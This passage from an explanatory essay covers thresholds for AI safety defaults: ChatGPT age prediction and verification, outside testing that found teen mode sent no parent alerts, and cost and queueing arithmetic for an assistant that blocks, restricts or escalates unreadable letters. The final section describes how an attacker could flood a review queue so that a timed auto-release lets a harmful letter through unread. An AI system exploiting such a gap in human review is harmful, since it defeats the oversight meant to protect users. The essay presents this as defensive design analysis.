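OpenAI will hear far more about the 45 adults who are restricted than about the 12 teenagers who get the adult version. Adults notice the restrictions and complain, as Saltzer and Schroeder would have predicted, but the teenagers have little reason to report the mistake. According to an OpenAI help page, teenagers who lose their protections too soon can have this corrected, but they have to start the process themselves. Complaints are therefore a misleading guide to where the threshold should be.

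Adults can leave the teen version by sending a live selfie or a photo of an identity document to Persona, an outside company. TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who threatened to cancel a subscription and delete the account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reports that OpenAI has conceded the scheme is "a privacy compromise for adults" but considers it worthwhile.

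Privacy groups object to age checks in general. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Age Verification Harms Users of All Ages* (2026), which is aimed mainly at laws that require such checks, argues that every method has serious privacy, accuracy or security problems and increases the risk of identity theft. OpenAI responds to such concerns in its help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, which says that Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, that OpenAI never receives either, and that anyone who prefers not to verify can usually stay in the teen version. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, because Persona still holds the images for up to seven days. Users who verify are also no longer subject to age prediction, which draws on the topics they discuss and when they use ChatGPT, so they are choosing which kind of information to give up.

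Verification, the way out of restricted service, can also fail. As of November 2026, it was not available to every account, and a bug caused the mobile apps to show the option to people who could not use it. An identity document has to be "easy to read", so an adult with a blurred passport photo has the same problem as the owner of the blurred letter.

Restriction also protects teenagers only if the restricted version is safe. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests by an institute at the advocacy group Common Sense Media. Testers posing as teenagers used accounts linked to a parent and talked about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour, but ChatGPT did not alert the parents. Some of the other protections worked. So (2026), in *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*, reports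 that Meetali Jain, who directs the campaign group Tech Justice Law, argued that nobody could hold OpenAI to its commitments if it monitored itself. The test results support her argument, because outside testing revealed the missing alerts.

The document assistant could restrict service by summarising an unreadable letter with its email, web and file tools switched off. Suppose this cuts the harm from a bad letter from 200 to 20, and each honest user loses 0.1 from the missing features. Under attack, the total loss from the pile is then about 1,200, compared with 1,998 for blocking it. Under random blurring, the loss is about 240, compared with 400 for passing it. Restriction produces a smaller loss than either simple default in both cases, so the operator does not need to know whether an attack is under way. The advantage disappears if the harm comes from the summary itself, as when the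 assistant misreads a dose, because switching off the tools does not prevent such errors.

### Queues, and what happens when nobody answers

Reviewers can also run out of time. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, warn that a robot that hands over control too readily can overwhelm its human operators and cause delays. If the document assistant sends 2,048 letters a day to a team that can read 500, the backlog grows by 1,548 a day. After five days, a new letter waits more than two weeks for review.

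Delays become long well before a team reaches its limit. If letters arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average time from arrival to verdict for a single reviewer is roughly s / (1 − u), where s is the average review time and u is the share of the day the reviewer is busy. If reviews average three minutes, a letter takes an average of six minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 30 minutes at 90% and an hour at 95%. A manager who cuts the team because reviewers are sometimes idle may therefore make the wait much longer.

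Asking users for a new scan before review shortens the queue. If 80% of honest users send a clear copy and no attacker does, about 400 harmless letters and 50 harmful ones remain, which the team can handle. But blocking all the remaining letters would stop only about 400 harmless ones, so reviewers would have to catch about 97% of the harmful letters to be worth their cost, compared with 85% before.

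That result assumes a wrongful block still counts as 1. If it counts as 10 for people who cannot send a better scan, because they have no other way to get help, reviewers need to catch only about 61%.

Every escalation also needs a time limit and a default action for when that limit expires. The principal at Kenwood tried to reach safety staff about a gun report that seemed unresolved, then turned to the police, which was reasonable for someone who had missed the cancellation. The district has since told administrators to contact one of two named directors about any concerns. A complete procedure would specify how long to wait for the directors and what to do if neither answers. Handing control to someone who is present but unprepared can be just as bad, as it was with the crew of Air France 447.

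The last default in the chain determines how the whole chain behaves under attack. Suppose the operator releases any letter that nobody has reviewed within 24 hours, to avoid keeping honest users waiting. An attacker can then fill the queue with thousands of harmless blurred letters and add a harmful one, which the assistant will release unread the next day. Limiting how many letters each account can have in the queue makes this harder. It is safer to give the user the restricted summary after 24 hours and withhold the full service until someone has read the letter.
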